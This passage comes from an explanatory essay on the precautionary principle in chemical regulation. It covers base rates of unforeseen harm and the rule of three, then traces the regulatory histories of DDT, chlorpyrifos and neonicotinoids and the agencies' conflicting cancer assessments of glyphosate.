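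The best answer to the always-conceivable objection is that people can count past surprises even when they cannot predict the next one. Suppose regulators find that 10 of 200 persistent industrial chemicals caused serious harm by a mechanism nobody had suggested when the chemicals went on sale. The base rate of surprise is then 5 percent. If they find one such case among 2,000 new crop varieties, the rate is 0.05 percent, so an unnamed harm is a hundred times as likely from the next persistent chemical as from the next variety. The warning "this chemical may hurt us in a way nobody has thought of" then passes the test of alternative causes and is no longer a mere possibility argument. A precaution that would prevent the harm and cost 1 percent of the possible loss would be worthwhile for the chemical but not for the variety.

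A fair count of surprises has to include pleasant ones, such as the discovery that aspirin helps to prevent heart attacks. But when a technology disturbs a system that already works well, unpleasant surprises will probably be more common, because a random change is more likely to damage such a system than to improve it. That is a good reason to treat interference with a balanced system as a sign of danger.

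Real base rates are hard to obtain. Some defenders appeal to what the encyclopedia calls "inductive evidence" from past regulation, but they mostly mean early warnings that officials disregarded, as with asbestos. Those cases support heeding warnings but reveal little about harms that nobody foresaw. Collections of disasters also leave out the products that caused no trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The rate also depends on the class of products chosen. An insecticide might be counted among all pesticides, among persistent pesticides, or perhaps in a chemical family with six members. The narrowest class is usually the most relevant, but six cases are too few for a reliable rate.

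Base rates also count against assuming the worst. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* imagines a new agent for bleaching paper whose by-products nobody has tested. Bleaching with chlorine produces dioxin, which the US Environmental Protection Agency described in 1985 as the most potent carcinogen ever tested in laboratory animals. As the essay interprets it, the precautionary principle requires assuming that the new by-products could be just as toxic, which would remove the reason to switch. But they are very probably less harmful, so if switching costs nothing, the mills should switch. A regulator could accept this and still order tests, because a low base rate of disasters still leaves some risk.

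### What a clean record proves

People who support a technology often answer talk of unknown harms by pointing to years of use without any trouble. A piece of statistics known as the rule of three shows how much such a record proves. If p is each user's risk, the chance that all n users escape harm is (1 − p)^n, as with repeated exposures to ruin. To find the risk at which so much luck would have a probability of only 5 percent, one solves

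(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n users have had no cases, one can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the risk is below 3/n.

| Users without a case | Upper limit on the risk | Cases still possible among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

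These are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. But a product whose safety record looks impressive could still harm many people if the harm is rare and the product is widely used.

The rule also assumes that researchers followed every user for long enough and would have noticed every case. Suppose a million people use a product, but only 600 have used it for twenty-five years. For a tumour that takes twenty-five years to develop, n is 600, and the upper limit is 1 in 200. Poor reporting also reduces the effective n. If doctors report one case in fifty, 30,000 users with no reported cases count as only 600, and the limit is again 1 in 200.

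The rule does not work at all for common diseases, because there will always be some cases. If 1 percent of people develop a disease anyway, 10,000 users will include about 100 patients, give or take 20 by chance. A product that gave the disease to one user in a thousand would add ten more, and nobody could tell from the total. If the disease had no other cause, those ten patients would be easy to notice. Chlorofluorocarbons, by contrast, appeared safe because nobody was looking for damage to the ozone layer, and counting refrigerator owners who had no complaints would not have revealed it.

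The same rule can apply to a class of technologies. If 150 modified crops had reached farmers without one unforeseen harm, the base rate of unforeseen harm for such crops would probably be below 3/150, or 2 percent, provided that someone had looked for harms and waited long enough for them to appear.

No safety record brings the upper limit on the probability of harm down to zero, so a critic can always say that safety remains unproved. A decision requires only knowing whether that limit is below the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. If a precaution costs 2 euros per user and would prevent an illness that costs 100,000 euros per case, that probability is 1 in 50,000. A record of 150,000 users with no cases would bring the limit down to that level. With 3,000 users, the limit would be 1 in 1,000, and the precaution might still be worthwhile.

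## Do safety tests catch harm in time? DDT, chlorpyrifos and neonicotinoids

Critics of precaution who, like Wildavsky, trust in learning from error still expect toxicity tests to keep the worst products off the market. Defenders of precaution reply that the tests miss important harms and that regulators correct their mistakes decades late. DDT, chlorpyrifos and the neonicotinoids all kill insects by disrupting their nervous systems, and all met the safety requirements of their day. Regulators later restricted them largely because of harms that the original tests could not have revealed.

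### DDT and the eggshells

DDT, which *State of the evidence 2017* calls the first widely used synthetic pesticide, reached American farmers in 1945, after armies had dusted soldiers and refugees with it to kill lice. Toxicologists had mainly asked whether it would poison people soon after contact, and by that standard it was far safer than the arsenic sprays it replaced. But scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration reported in 1945 that dogs stored DDT in their fat and passed it on in their milk, and in 1947 that high doses produced some liver tumours in rats. Neither warning stopped sales, because the federal pesticide law of 1947 was mostly about accurate labels.

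DDT breaks down slowly, mainly into a related compound called DDE, and both dissolve in fat, so they build up in food chains, as the imaginary insecticide in the previous section did. In a Long Island salt marsh in the 1960s, George Woodwell and colleagues measured 0.04 parts per million of DDT and its breakdown products in plankton and 75 parts per million in a ring-billed gull, almost 1,900 times as much.

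Scientists discovered the damage to birds through old egg collections. British peregrine falcons were disappearing, and the biologist Derek Ratcliffe kept finding broken eggs in their nests. He weighed shells from the collections and reported in 1967 that peregrine shells from the late 1940s onwards, soon after DDT came into use, were about 19 percent lighter for their size than earlier ones. Two years later, American experimenters fed DDE to mallards, which then laid thinner-shelled eggs that cracked more often. A test for poisoning could not have revealed this, because the adult birds looked healthy. Even a breeding test on chickens, the obvious laboratory bird, would probably have missed it, since DDE hardly affects their shells.

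In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cancelled almost all remaining uses of DDT on crops. This was 27 years after farmers began using it and five years after Ratcliffe's paper. Peregrines recovered with the help of captive breeding and left the US endangered species list in 1999. Trial and error worked here, but it took half a century and would have failed for any species that died out first.

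Evidence about people took even longer. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* counts more than 500 studies of DDT and breast cancer, with inconsistent results. Most measured DDT in women's blood at diagnosis, often decades after the exposure that may have mattered. *DDT and Breast Cancer in Young Women* (Cohn, Wolff and colleagues, 2007) avoided this problem by using blood taken from women in Oakland, California, just after they gave birth, between 1959 and 1967. It compared 129 women who developed breast cancer before the age of 50 with 129 who did not. Among women born after 1931, who were under 14 when DDT came into wide use, those with high levels had about five times the risk of those with low levels (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 17).

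Tarone (2008) objected in *DDT and Breast Cancer* that the fivefold risk appeared only in this subgroup, and only after an adjustment for a second form of DDT. Without the adjustment, none of the differences was statistically significant. The objection is serious because both forms come from the same product and tend to rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate in so few women. A later study followed the daughters of women in the same cohort. According to *Environmental exposures during windows of susceptibility for breast cancer*, daughters whose mothers had high levels of DDT during pregnancy had nearly four times the risk of breast cancer up to age 52.

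In 2015, IARC classified DDT as probably carcinogenic (Group 2A), based on animal experiments and limited human evidence for cancers other than breast cancer. It left open whether early exposure causes breast cancer. A regulator who had waited for the study of the daughters, published the same year, would have acted 43 years later than Ruckelshaus.

### DDT and malaria

Ruckelshaus's DDT ban, which some critics call a false alarm that caused millions of deaths from malaria, applied only to the United States, where malaria had already disappeared. It left DDT legal for public health and for export. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants, also allows governments to use DDT against disease-carrying insects where they have no equally effective alternative. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) reports that many governments, particularly in Africa,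 told the treaty's 2025 meeting that they still needed DDT. The meeting agreed, but called the need "justified only in a few specific settings".

Resistance in mosquitoes has greatly limited DDT's usefulness. When farmers spray cotton with DDT, they also kill the susceptible mosquitoes breeding nearby, and the survivors pass on their resistance. Resistant malaria mosquitoes appeared in Greece in the early 1950s, and resistance was one reason the World Health Organization gave up its global malaria eradication campaign in 1969. A ban on spraying crops with DDT therefore probably helped keep it effective inside houses.

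Critics are right that people can die when a country gives up DDT for malaria control. South Africa replaced it in 1996 with pyrethroids, another class of insecticide. A mosquito species that resisted pyrethroids but not DDT returned, and reported malaria cases rose to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government went back to DDT and cases fell steeply, although a better drug introduced at about the same time also helped. Manuel (2007), in *DDT and Breast Cancer Revisited*, notes that few substitutes are as cheap or as effective against malaria. Spraying bedroom walls puts far less DDT into rivers and food chains than spraying fields does, and it does much more good, so a regulator can permit DDT in homes and still ban it on farms without contradiction.

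### Chlorpyrifos and children's brains

Chlorpyrifos, which Dow introduced in 1965, is an organophosphate insecticide. Organophosphates block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need to switch off their signals. A large dose causes nausea and tremors and can stop a person's breathing. Regulators therefore set limits by measuring how strongly a dose inhibited the enzyme in animals, and assumed that any dose too small to do this was harmless. Experiments on young rodents undermined that assumption. *Brain Abnormalities in Children Exposed Prenatally to the Pesticide Chlorpyrifos* (Peterson, Delavari and colleagues, 2025) explains that doses too low to inhibit the enzyme can still hinder the formation of nerve cells and the connections between them.

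The United States ended household use of chlorpyrifos in 2001. Potera (2012), in *Newly Discovered Mechanism for Chlorpyrifos Effects on Neurodevelopment*, reports that this followed a revised EPA risk assessment that called for stronger protection of children and workers. The main human studies of brain development came later, so the decision was precautionary in the strict sense.

Researchers at Columbia University produced the most influential of those studies. Between 1998 and 2006 they recruited 727 pregnant African American and Dominican women in northern Manhattan, where people often sprayed their homes against pests. They measured chlorpyrifos in blood from the mother or the umbilical cord at birth, then tested the children as they grew up. In 2011, Virginia Rauh and colleagues reported that at age seven, the children's IQ was 1.4 percent lower and their working memory 2.8 percent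 lower for each standard deviation increase in exposure.

A loss of 1.4 IQ points matters across a population, even though no parent would notice it in one child. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 23,000 of every million children score below 70. If every child lost 1.4 points, that number would rise to about 28,000.

In the latest follow-up, Peterson's team scanned the brains of 270 of the children at ages 6 to 14. The more chlorpyrifos a child had been exposed to before birth, the thicker the cortex in many frontal and temporal regions and the lower the blood flow across most of the brain. Children whose exposure was one standard deviation higher tapped a finger about 0.3 standard deviations more slowly. The researchers saw no threshold below which the associations disappeared.

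The scans leave several doubts. Only two measures of behaviour, finger speed and a test of finger sequences, passed the study's strict test of significance. IQ did not, and the changes in the brain did not explain the slower fingers. *Pediatric Exposures to Neurotoxicants* describes an earlier study of 40 children from the same cohort, which found that the frontal cortex was thinner in the more exposed children, whereas the later study found it thicker. The researchers did not measure other insecticides. Exposure also fell quickly after 2001, so the most exposed children were mostly the earliest born, and other changes over those years might account for some of the difference. The evidence that chlorpyrifos harms the developing brain is stronger than the evidence for any particular change on a scan, because it also includes animal experiments and studies of two other groups of American children.

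### The manufacturer's rat study

Dow had paid for a study of this question in 1997–98. A contract laboratory gave pregnant rats 0, 0.3, 1 or 5 milligrams of chlorpyrifos per kilogram of body weight a day and examined their pups. The laboratory reported harm only at the highest dose, which also made the mothers ill, and attributed the pups' smaller brains to poor nutrition.

Twenty years later, Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018), in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, obtained the raw data under freedom of information laws. They found that the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, was 8 to 11 percent lower in height, relative to brain weight, in pups on the two smaller doses. The laboratory had compared brain weight with an average over all regions, which can hide damage to one of them. They also found two weaknesses in the design:

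- A rat's brain grows fastest after birth, a human's before it. The laboratory kept dosing the mothers after they gave birth, but little chlorpyrifos passes into milk, so the pups received least when they were most vulnerable.
- As a check on its methods, the laboratory had exposed other rats to lead, which is known to damage developing brains, and had failed to detect any effect on behaviour. The absence of behavioural effects from chlorpyrifos therefore means little.

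Five scientists from Corteva, Dow and the testing company Charles River defended the design, conduct and interpretation of the study (Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues (2019), in *Letter to the editor regarding "safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"*). One of them, Alan Hoberman, had co-written the published version of the original study. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which was highly significant and appeared in both sexes. However, each group contained only six pups of each sex, and Mie and colleagues picked the cerebellum from nine measured regions because the published summary looked suspicious. Even with these limitations, the result was at least a reason to repeat the experiment in 1999.

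The dispute mattered because American and European regulators relied on different evidence. In 2016 EPA scientists used the studies of children to propose a limit for toddlers of 0.0017 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The EU's acceptable daily intake, which was based on enzyme inhibition in rats, was 1 microgram per kilogram, almost 600 times as high. Mie and colleagues cite an American estimate that a typical child aged one or two took in 0.027 micrograms per kilogram a day from food, which was 16 times the proposed American limit but less than 3 percent of the European one.

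### Where chlorpyrifos stands now

Europe then went further than the United States. It had already cut its limit for chlorpyrifos tenfold in 2013, and in 2019 its experts concluded that the smallest dose in the rat study, 0.3 milligrams, harmed brain development. *Improving the Risk Assessment of Pesticides* explains that they could not set a safe intake because they also could not rule out damage to genes. Most of the experts thought the studies of children supported the concern, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019). The EU refused to renew chlorpyrifos's approval in January 2020.

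In the United States, campaigners petitioned the EPA in 2007 to end all uses of chlorpyrifos on food. The agency did so in 2021, under a court order, but another court overturned the decision in 2023. EPA (2024) then proposed to allow it on only eleven food and feed crops, including apples, soybeans and wheat, and only in certain states. The agency estimated that this could cut use by 70 percent from past levels. Earthjustice objected, in *EPA Proposes Limited Ban on Chlorpyrifos Pesticide*, that the agency had not yet decided whether the remaining uses were safe. Martin (2026), in *Chlorpyrifos Parkinson's Lawsuit Puts Pesticide Exposure Back in Spotlight*, reports that manufacturers have cancelled most other food uses, but that the EPA was still reviewing chlorpyrifos in November 2026, nineteen years after the petition.

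In 2025 the members of the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, effective 16 December 2026. Their expert committee had recommended seven exemptions, but governments adopted 22, citing food security and a lack of proven alternatives. Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network (2025), in *PAN International at Stockholm*, complained that the committee had not reviewed the additions. According to COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*, countries can register to keep using chlorpyrifos for five years against, for example, locusts, cattle ticks and pests of 18 crops. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2019/1021* (2026) allows none of these exemptions in the EU. The United States has not ratified the treaty.

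### Neonicotinoids and bees

Neonicotinoids came onto the market in the 1990s and became the most widely used insecticides in the world, largely because companies sold seeds already coated with them, as *Comparative Sublethal Toxicity of Three Neonicotinoids in Red-Winged Blackbirds* explains. The growing plant absorbs the coating and becomes poisonous to insects that feed on it. Farmers can spray less, but the plant also carries traces of the chemical into its pollen and nectar. Birds eat some of the coated seeds, and any coating the plants don't absorb stays in the soil or washes into water. *Pilot study on neonicotinoids in Finnish waterbirds* cites a survey that found one neonicotinoid, imidacloprid, in 36 percent of blood samples from land birds in non-farming parts of North America.

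In the standard bee test, technicians gave adult honeybees a single dose of pesticide and counted the dead over about two days. Pollen and nectar usually contain too little neonicotinoid to kill a bee that quickly. In 2012, *Science* published two experiments that tested for less immediate harm. Mickaël Henry and colleagues glued radio tags to honeybees, fed some of them a small dose of the neonicotinoid thiamethoxam and released them away from the hive. More of the dosed bees than the undosed ones failed to find their way home. Penelope Whitehorn and colleagues fed bumblebee colonies another neonicotinoid, imidacloprid, at levels like those in flowering crops, then let them forage outdoors. These colonies produced 85 percent fewer new queens than untreated ones, and only queens survive the winter to found the next year's colonies.

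In early 2013 the EU's food safety authority reported risks to bees and gaps in the data, and that year the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoids on crops attractive to bees. Manufacturers argued that laboratory doses were unrealistic, and Bayer and Syngenta helped pay for a large field trial. Ben Woodcock and colleagues placed bees beside 33 fields of oilseed rape in Britain, Germany and Hungary, some sown with neonicotinoid-coated seed and some without, and published the results in 2017. In Hungary, honeybee colonies near fields treated with clothianidin had 24 percent fewer workers the following spring. In Germany there was no lasting harm, and some measures improved. Across the three countries, bumblebees and solitary bees reproduced less where their nests contained more neonicotinoid residue.

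Both sides said the trial supported them. The science writer Jon Entine counted 254 comparisons with usable data, of which nine showed harm, seven showed a benefit and 238 showed no significant effect. At a 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce about 13 apparent effects among 254 independent comparisons, so 16 is unremarkable. But with only a few fields per country, a comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. The link between residues and wild bees' reproduction is also harder to dismiss than the scattered results for honeybees, because that analysis compared bees by the residues that actually reached their nests.

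The EU extended the restrictions to all outdoor use in 2018. That year its General Court rejected Bayer's and Syngenta's challenge to the 2013 rules, finding that the precautionary principle allowed the Commission to act while the science remained uncertain. But on the same day, the court struck down most of a similar restriction on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not examined the consequences of acting and of not acting, as its own guidelines of 2000 required. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in the neonicotinoid case in 2021.

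### After the restrictions

Oilseed rape growers bore much of the cost. Without the seed coating, young plants are exposed to flea beetles. Many farmers sprayed pyrethroids instead, but many of the beetles now resist them. *An overview of agricultural neonicotinoid regulation in the EU, Canada, and the United States* cites a study, commissioned by Bayer and Syngenta, that put the average yield loss at 4 percent, ranging from under 1 to 20 percent, and the total cost at $977 million between 2013 and 2017. In Sweden, neither yields nor the area under oilseed rape changed much, perhaps because cold winters kill more pests and fewer pests there resist pyrethroids. British farmers cut their oilseed rape area from about 750,000 hectares in 2012 to about 300,000 in 2021, although dry autumns also made the crop harder to establish.

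Governments softened the restrictions with emergency permits. A virus spread by aphids cut the French sugar beet harvest by roughly 30 percent in 2020, and France then let beet growers use coated seed again for two seasons. The Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that member states could not use emergency permits to allow seed coatings that the EU had expressly banned.

There is still little evidence of recovery. Thomas Perrot and colleagues compared bird counts at more than 1,900 French sites before and after the 2018 ban, and reported in 2025 that insect-eating birds had increased by 2 to 3 percent by 2022 where neonicotinoid use had been heavy. *Intergenerational Effects of Neonicotinoid Thiacloprid in Murine Prostate Tissue* calls this recovery tentative and suggests that residues in the soil may be slowing it. Researchers have found three banned neonicotinoids in French farm soil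 years after the ban, and *Human-Caused High Direct Mortality in Birds* asks whether they persisted or whether farmers broke the law. For wild bees, the EU had no continent-wide count from 2013 to compare with later ones, so it can estimate the restrictions' cost to farmers far better than their effect on bees.

### What the tests were built to find

The tests of the time could usually show whether a single substance would soon kill a healthy adult animal or make it visibly ill. They were much worse at detecting damage that depends on age, species or combination with other chemicals.

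Age mattered most for chlorpyrifos. Colborn (2005), in *A Case for Revisiting the Safety of Pesticides*, points out that most harm to development is invisible at birth and shows up only in how a person later behaves and functions. Bjørling-Poulsen, Andersen and Grandjean (2008), in *Potential developmental neurotoxicity of pesticides used in Europe*, report that European approval still did not require tests for such effects. Damage that appears late in life is no easier to find, because rats do not live long enough for a test to replicate decades of exposure. Martin cites Californian research in which people with the highest long-term exposure to chlorpyrifos were more than 2.5 times as likely to develop Parkinson's disease.

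Tests can also miss a harm because of the species chosen. Tests on chickens would have given false reassurance about DDT, and a honeybee colony with tens of thousands of workers can survive losses that a solitary bee could not. Testing one substance at a time also misses the effects of mixtures. In a 2004 laboratory experiment, Iwasa and colleagues found that the fungicide propiconazole made the neonicotinoid thiacloprid about 560 times as toxic to honeybees, probably because the fungicide stopped the bees from breaking down the insecticide. Farmers may use both on the same crop, although bees in a field seldom receive such high doses together.

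Regulators have filled some of these gaps. They now check whether a pesticide persists and builds up in fat, and they can demand studies of brain development. But they usually added such tests after a product had caused the harm in question, so the tests remain weakest against new kinds of damage. Three insecticides chosen because something went wrong cannot show how often that happens. They do show where the time went:

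| Insecticide | Use began | Key evidence of the missed harm | Restriction on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT | 1945 | 1967, thinner eggshells | 1972, United States |
| Chlorpyrifos | 1965 | 2006, slower development in exposed toddlers | 2020, EU |
| Neonicotinoids | 1990s | 2012, lost honeybees and missing queens | 2013, EU |

In each case, the harm took longer to find than to act on: 22 years to find and five to act on for DDT, 41 and 14 for chlorpyrifos, and nearly two decades and one year for neonicotinoids. A lower standard of proof could have shortened only the delay in acting, except where there were earlier warnings to act on, as when the United States ended household use of chlorpyrifos. To find the harm sooner, someone would have had to weigh eggshells, test children or track bees much earlier.

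## Glyphosate: why agencies reading similar evidence disagree

Regulators were late to learn what harm DDT, chlorpyrifos and the neonicotinoids did because nobody had run the right tests. By contrast, toxicologists have completed more than a dozen long-term cancer studies in rats and mice on glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, and epidemiologists have followed tens of thousands of farmers. Agencies still disagree about whether the results show a danger of cancer. They disagree mostly over the knowledge condition, which is how much evidence of harm is enough to justify precaution.

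Glyphosate blocks an enzyme, EPSP synthase, that plants need to make three of the amino acids in their proteins. A sprayed plant stops growing and dies within days or weeks. Animals lack this enzyme and get these amino acids from food, so toxicologists expected glyphosate to do people little harm. It could still cause cancer in some other way, for example by damaging DNA. Monsanto began selling glyphosate as Roundup in the 1970s, and use rose steeply after 1996, when crops that survive it went on sale. The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences estimates that American farms used about 280 million pounds (127,000 tonnes) a year between 2012 and 2018. Farm workers, professional sprayers and people who manufacture it are the most exposed.

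### What the agencies concluded

| Agency | Year | Conclusion on cancer |
|---|---|---|
| IARC | 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans (Group 2A) |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans |
| Joint UN food and health agencies' panel on pesticide residues | 2016 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through the diet |
| European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) | 2017, 2022 | Evidence does not justify classifying it as a carcinogen |
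| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 2017 | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans |

IARC found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in humans, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of cancers of the white blood cells. It found sufficient evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in rodents, and strong evidence that it can damage DNA and cause oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that injures cells.

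According to EPA's web page *Glyphosate*, IARC assessed the hazard, while EPA assessed the risk at the exposures it expects. This difference does reconcile IARC's finding with the UN panel's, which covered only residues in food.

The distinction between hazard and risk does not explain why IARC disagrees with the other agencies. EPA's conclusion that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" uses a category from its guidelines for describing cancer hazard. ECHA also classifies hazards without regard to exposure, and it too decided not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. EU law bars almost any pesticide ingredient that the EU classifies as a known or presumed human carcinogen. If ECHA had judged the rodent studies as IARC did, the EU would probably have had to ban glyphosate, however little of it people eat.

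### Different studies and different products

The agencies also relied on different studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while regulators can also use the studies that companies must submit for approval, many of them unpublished. In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the tests for genetic damage used by EPA and IARC. He found that EPA relied mainly on unpublished company tests, 99 percent of which were negative, while IARC relied mainly on published tests, 70 percent of which were positive.

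Benbrook has worked as an expert for people suing Monsanto, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Plausible explanations include companies' interest in negative results and journals' interest in positive ones. Company studies follow prescribed methods, and regulators can demand the raw data, whereas academics often do not supply theirs. But outsiders had little chance to check the company studies. In 2019 the EU's General Court ordered EFSA to release more of the company cancer studies it had used.

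Many company tests also examined pure glyphosate, whereas many academic tests examined the products that people actually spray. Those products contain surfactants, soap-like chemicals that help the liquid stick to a leaf and enter it. Some surfactants are more toxic than glyphosate itself, and in 2016 the EU banned one family of them, the polyethoxylated tallow amines, from glyphosate products. IARC gave considerable weight to the results for mixtures. EFSA assesses the active ingredient and an example product, and member states assess the other products. Both agencies could therefore be right if glyphosate is harmless but some products containing it are not, though farmers who spray those products would still be at risk.

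### Five mice with lymphoma

The choice of statistical test can also decide whether an experiment counts as evidence of cancer. Portier, a statistician who advised IARC's 2015 panel and later testified for people suing Monsanto, gives an example from a 2009 company study of male mice, which regulators assessed but IARC could not, because too little of its data was public:

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | 0 | 71.4 | 234 | 810 |
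|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice with malignant lymphoma | 0 of 51 | 1 of 51 | 2 of 51 | 5 of 51 |

One test compares mice given the highest dose with undosed mice. If glyphosate had no effect, chance would put all five lymphomas in the dosed group 2.8 percent of the time, below the conventional 5 percent limit for significance. But counting the equally lopsided opposite result, with all five among the undosed mice, doubles the figure to 5.6 percent, which is not significant. A trend test, which uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, gives 0.7 percent.

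EPA's guidelines accept a significant result from either a trend test across doses or a pairwise comparison between groups. The German authorities who prepared the EU's 2015 assessment at first relied on the companies' own statistics, which were mostly pairwise comparisons, and this made some tumour increases easy to overlook.

Regulators had other reasons for doubt. Untreated mice of this strain often develop lymphomas, so the zero in the first column may have been luck. If two of the undosed mice had developed the disease, a difference at least as large as the one remaining would arise by chance about 22 percent of the time. Toxicologists also examine dozens of organs in both sexes, which increases the chance of false positives. Forty independent comparisons at the 5 percent level would produce about two on average, although rare tumours produce fewer. The statistician Robert Tarone, who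 also criticised the study of DDT and breast cancer, argued in 2018 that IARC had counted increases in tumours and neglected decreases in the experiments it did assess.

The best protection against such flukes is to check whether a result recurs. In *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, Portier (2020) reanalysed the long-term rodent studies together and concluded that several tumours, including lymphomas in this strain of mouse, increased too consistently to be explained by chance. Some of the increases came at doses above 1,000 mg/kg a day, to which EPA gave little weight because people are never exposed to doses near that level. This is a sensible reason to doubt the risk from food but a weaker reason to deny the hazard, because toxicologists use high doses so that a few dozen animals can reveal a rare effect.

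### Farmers and non-Hodgkin lymphoma

The largest single study of people is the Agricultural Health Study, which enrolled licensed pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina between 1993 and 1997. In 2018 Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues reported on 54,251 of them, of whom 83 percent had used glyphosate. Cancer registries supplied the diagnoses up to 2012 or 2013. The quarter of users with the heaviest use had 0.87 times the non-users' rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20). For acute myeloid leukaemia, a rarer blood cancer, the relative risk was 2.44, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 6.32.

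A year later, Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined this cohort with five case-control studies and reported that the most exposed people had a relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma of 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75). They used the most exposed group from each study because a real effect should be easiest to see there.

| Study | Most exposed group | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural Health Study, 2018 | Heaviest use, counting only exposure at least 20 years earlier | 1.12 (0.83–1.51) |
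| Canada, 2001 | More than two days a year | 2.12 (1.20–3.73) |
| Sweden, 2002 | Any use | 1.85 (0.55–6.20) |
| US Midwest, 2003 | Any use | 2.10 (1.10–4.00) |
| Sweden, 2008 | More than ten days in total | 2.36 (1.04–5.37) |
| France, 2009 | Any use | 1.00 (0.50–2.20) |

A meta-analysis of this kind gives precise studies more weight, so the Agricultural Health Study contributes slightly more than half of the result. The other five studies alone give a combined risk of 1.84 (interval 1.33 to 2.55). Zhang's team chose the figure of 1.12 from the Agricultural Health Study because lymphomas may take decades to develop. Using that study's main figure of 0.87 instead lowers the combined risk to about 1.25 (interval 1.0 to 1.6).

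Whether readers see a danger here therefore depends largely on how much they trust each study design. In the case-control studies, patients recalled their past spraying, so recall bias could have inflated the results. In three studies, the "most exposed" group also included anyone who had ever used glyphosate. Members of the Agricultural Health Study reported their spraying before anyone fell ill, which avoids recall bias. But more than a third of them did not answer the follow-up questionnaire. The researchers had to estimate these members' later use just as glyphosate was spreading fast, and errors in such estimates usually make a real effect look smaller.

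The cohort deserves more weight, but its confidence interval is consistent with an increase in risk of up to 20 percent among the heaviest users. About 2 in 100 Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma in their lifetime. If Zhang's relative risk of 1.41 were correct and causal, that would rise to nearly 3 in 100 among the most exposed. This would be a serious risk for a farm worker, but we can infer little from it about the risk to someone who eats the crop.

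In a second 2019 paper, Maria Leon and colleagues pooled data on 316,000 farmers in France, Norway and the United States, including those in the Agricultural Health Study. They found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.77 to 1.18), but a relative risk of 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85) for its most common subtype. EPA reviewed both 2019 papers and kept its conclusion.

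EPA had written that conflicting studies did not allow it to determine whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that this conclusion did not support EPA's classification of glyphosate as "not likely to be carcinogenic", and that EPA had departed from its own guidelines when it discounted rodent tumours. A precautionary rule may call for action when an agency cannot tell whether a chemical causes cancer, but not when the agency concludes that it probably does not.

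### One review, two opposite readings

In late 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services asked NIEHS to examine the evidence again. NIEHS scientists released reviews of the animal and human studies in November 2026. Gillam (2026) reports in *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* that the review of human studies found a "positive association" between glyphosate products and cancers of the blood and lymph system. The review of animal studies also found an association with tumours.

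*Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), from the environmental group Center for Biological Diversity, presented the reviews as confirming IARC's grade and blamed EPA's methods for the difference. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026), by the blogger Health Nerd, drew the opposite conclusion. The two human studies that NIEHS rated highest, one of them the Agricultural Health Study, found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The reviewers also wrote that different studies found links with different types of the disease, so "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out".

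That sentence is less damaging to IARC than it looks, because IARC calls human evidence "limited" when a causal link is credible but chance, bias or confounding could still explain the findings. The NIEHS scientists thus described the human evidence much as IARC had in 2015, but they did not confirm the 2A grade. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues, 2026) was part of a plan to grade the strength of the evidence, a step NIEHS later dropped. In their summary, the scientists wrote only that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" and that the effects were generally small and did not recur in every study.

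### The 2025 rat study

The main new experiment in those reviews came from the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer research centre. Simona Panzacchi and colleagues gave more than 1,000 rats pure glyphosate or one of two commercial products in their drinking water, from before birth until the age of two. The daily doses were 0.5, 5 and 50 mg/kg. The lowest equals the EU's acceptable daily intake, and EU regulators had considered the highest harmless to animals.

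The researchers reported increases in tumours of many organs. Environmental Health News' *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers* notes that these included leukaemia in all the exposed groups, even at the lowest dose. Several of the rats died of leukaemia before they were a year old, which is very unusual in this strain. If regulators accepted these findings, they could no longer defend the present acceptable intake, because it would match a dose that causes cancer. Applying the usual safety factor of 100 would lower the limit to 0.005 mg/kg or less.

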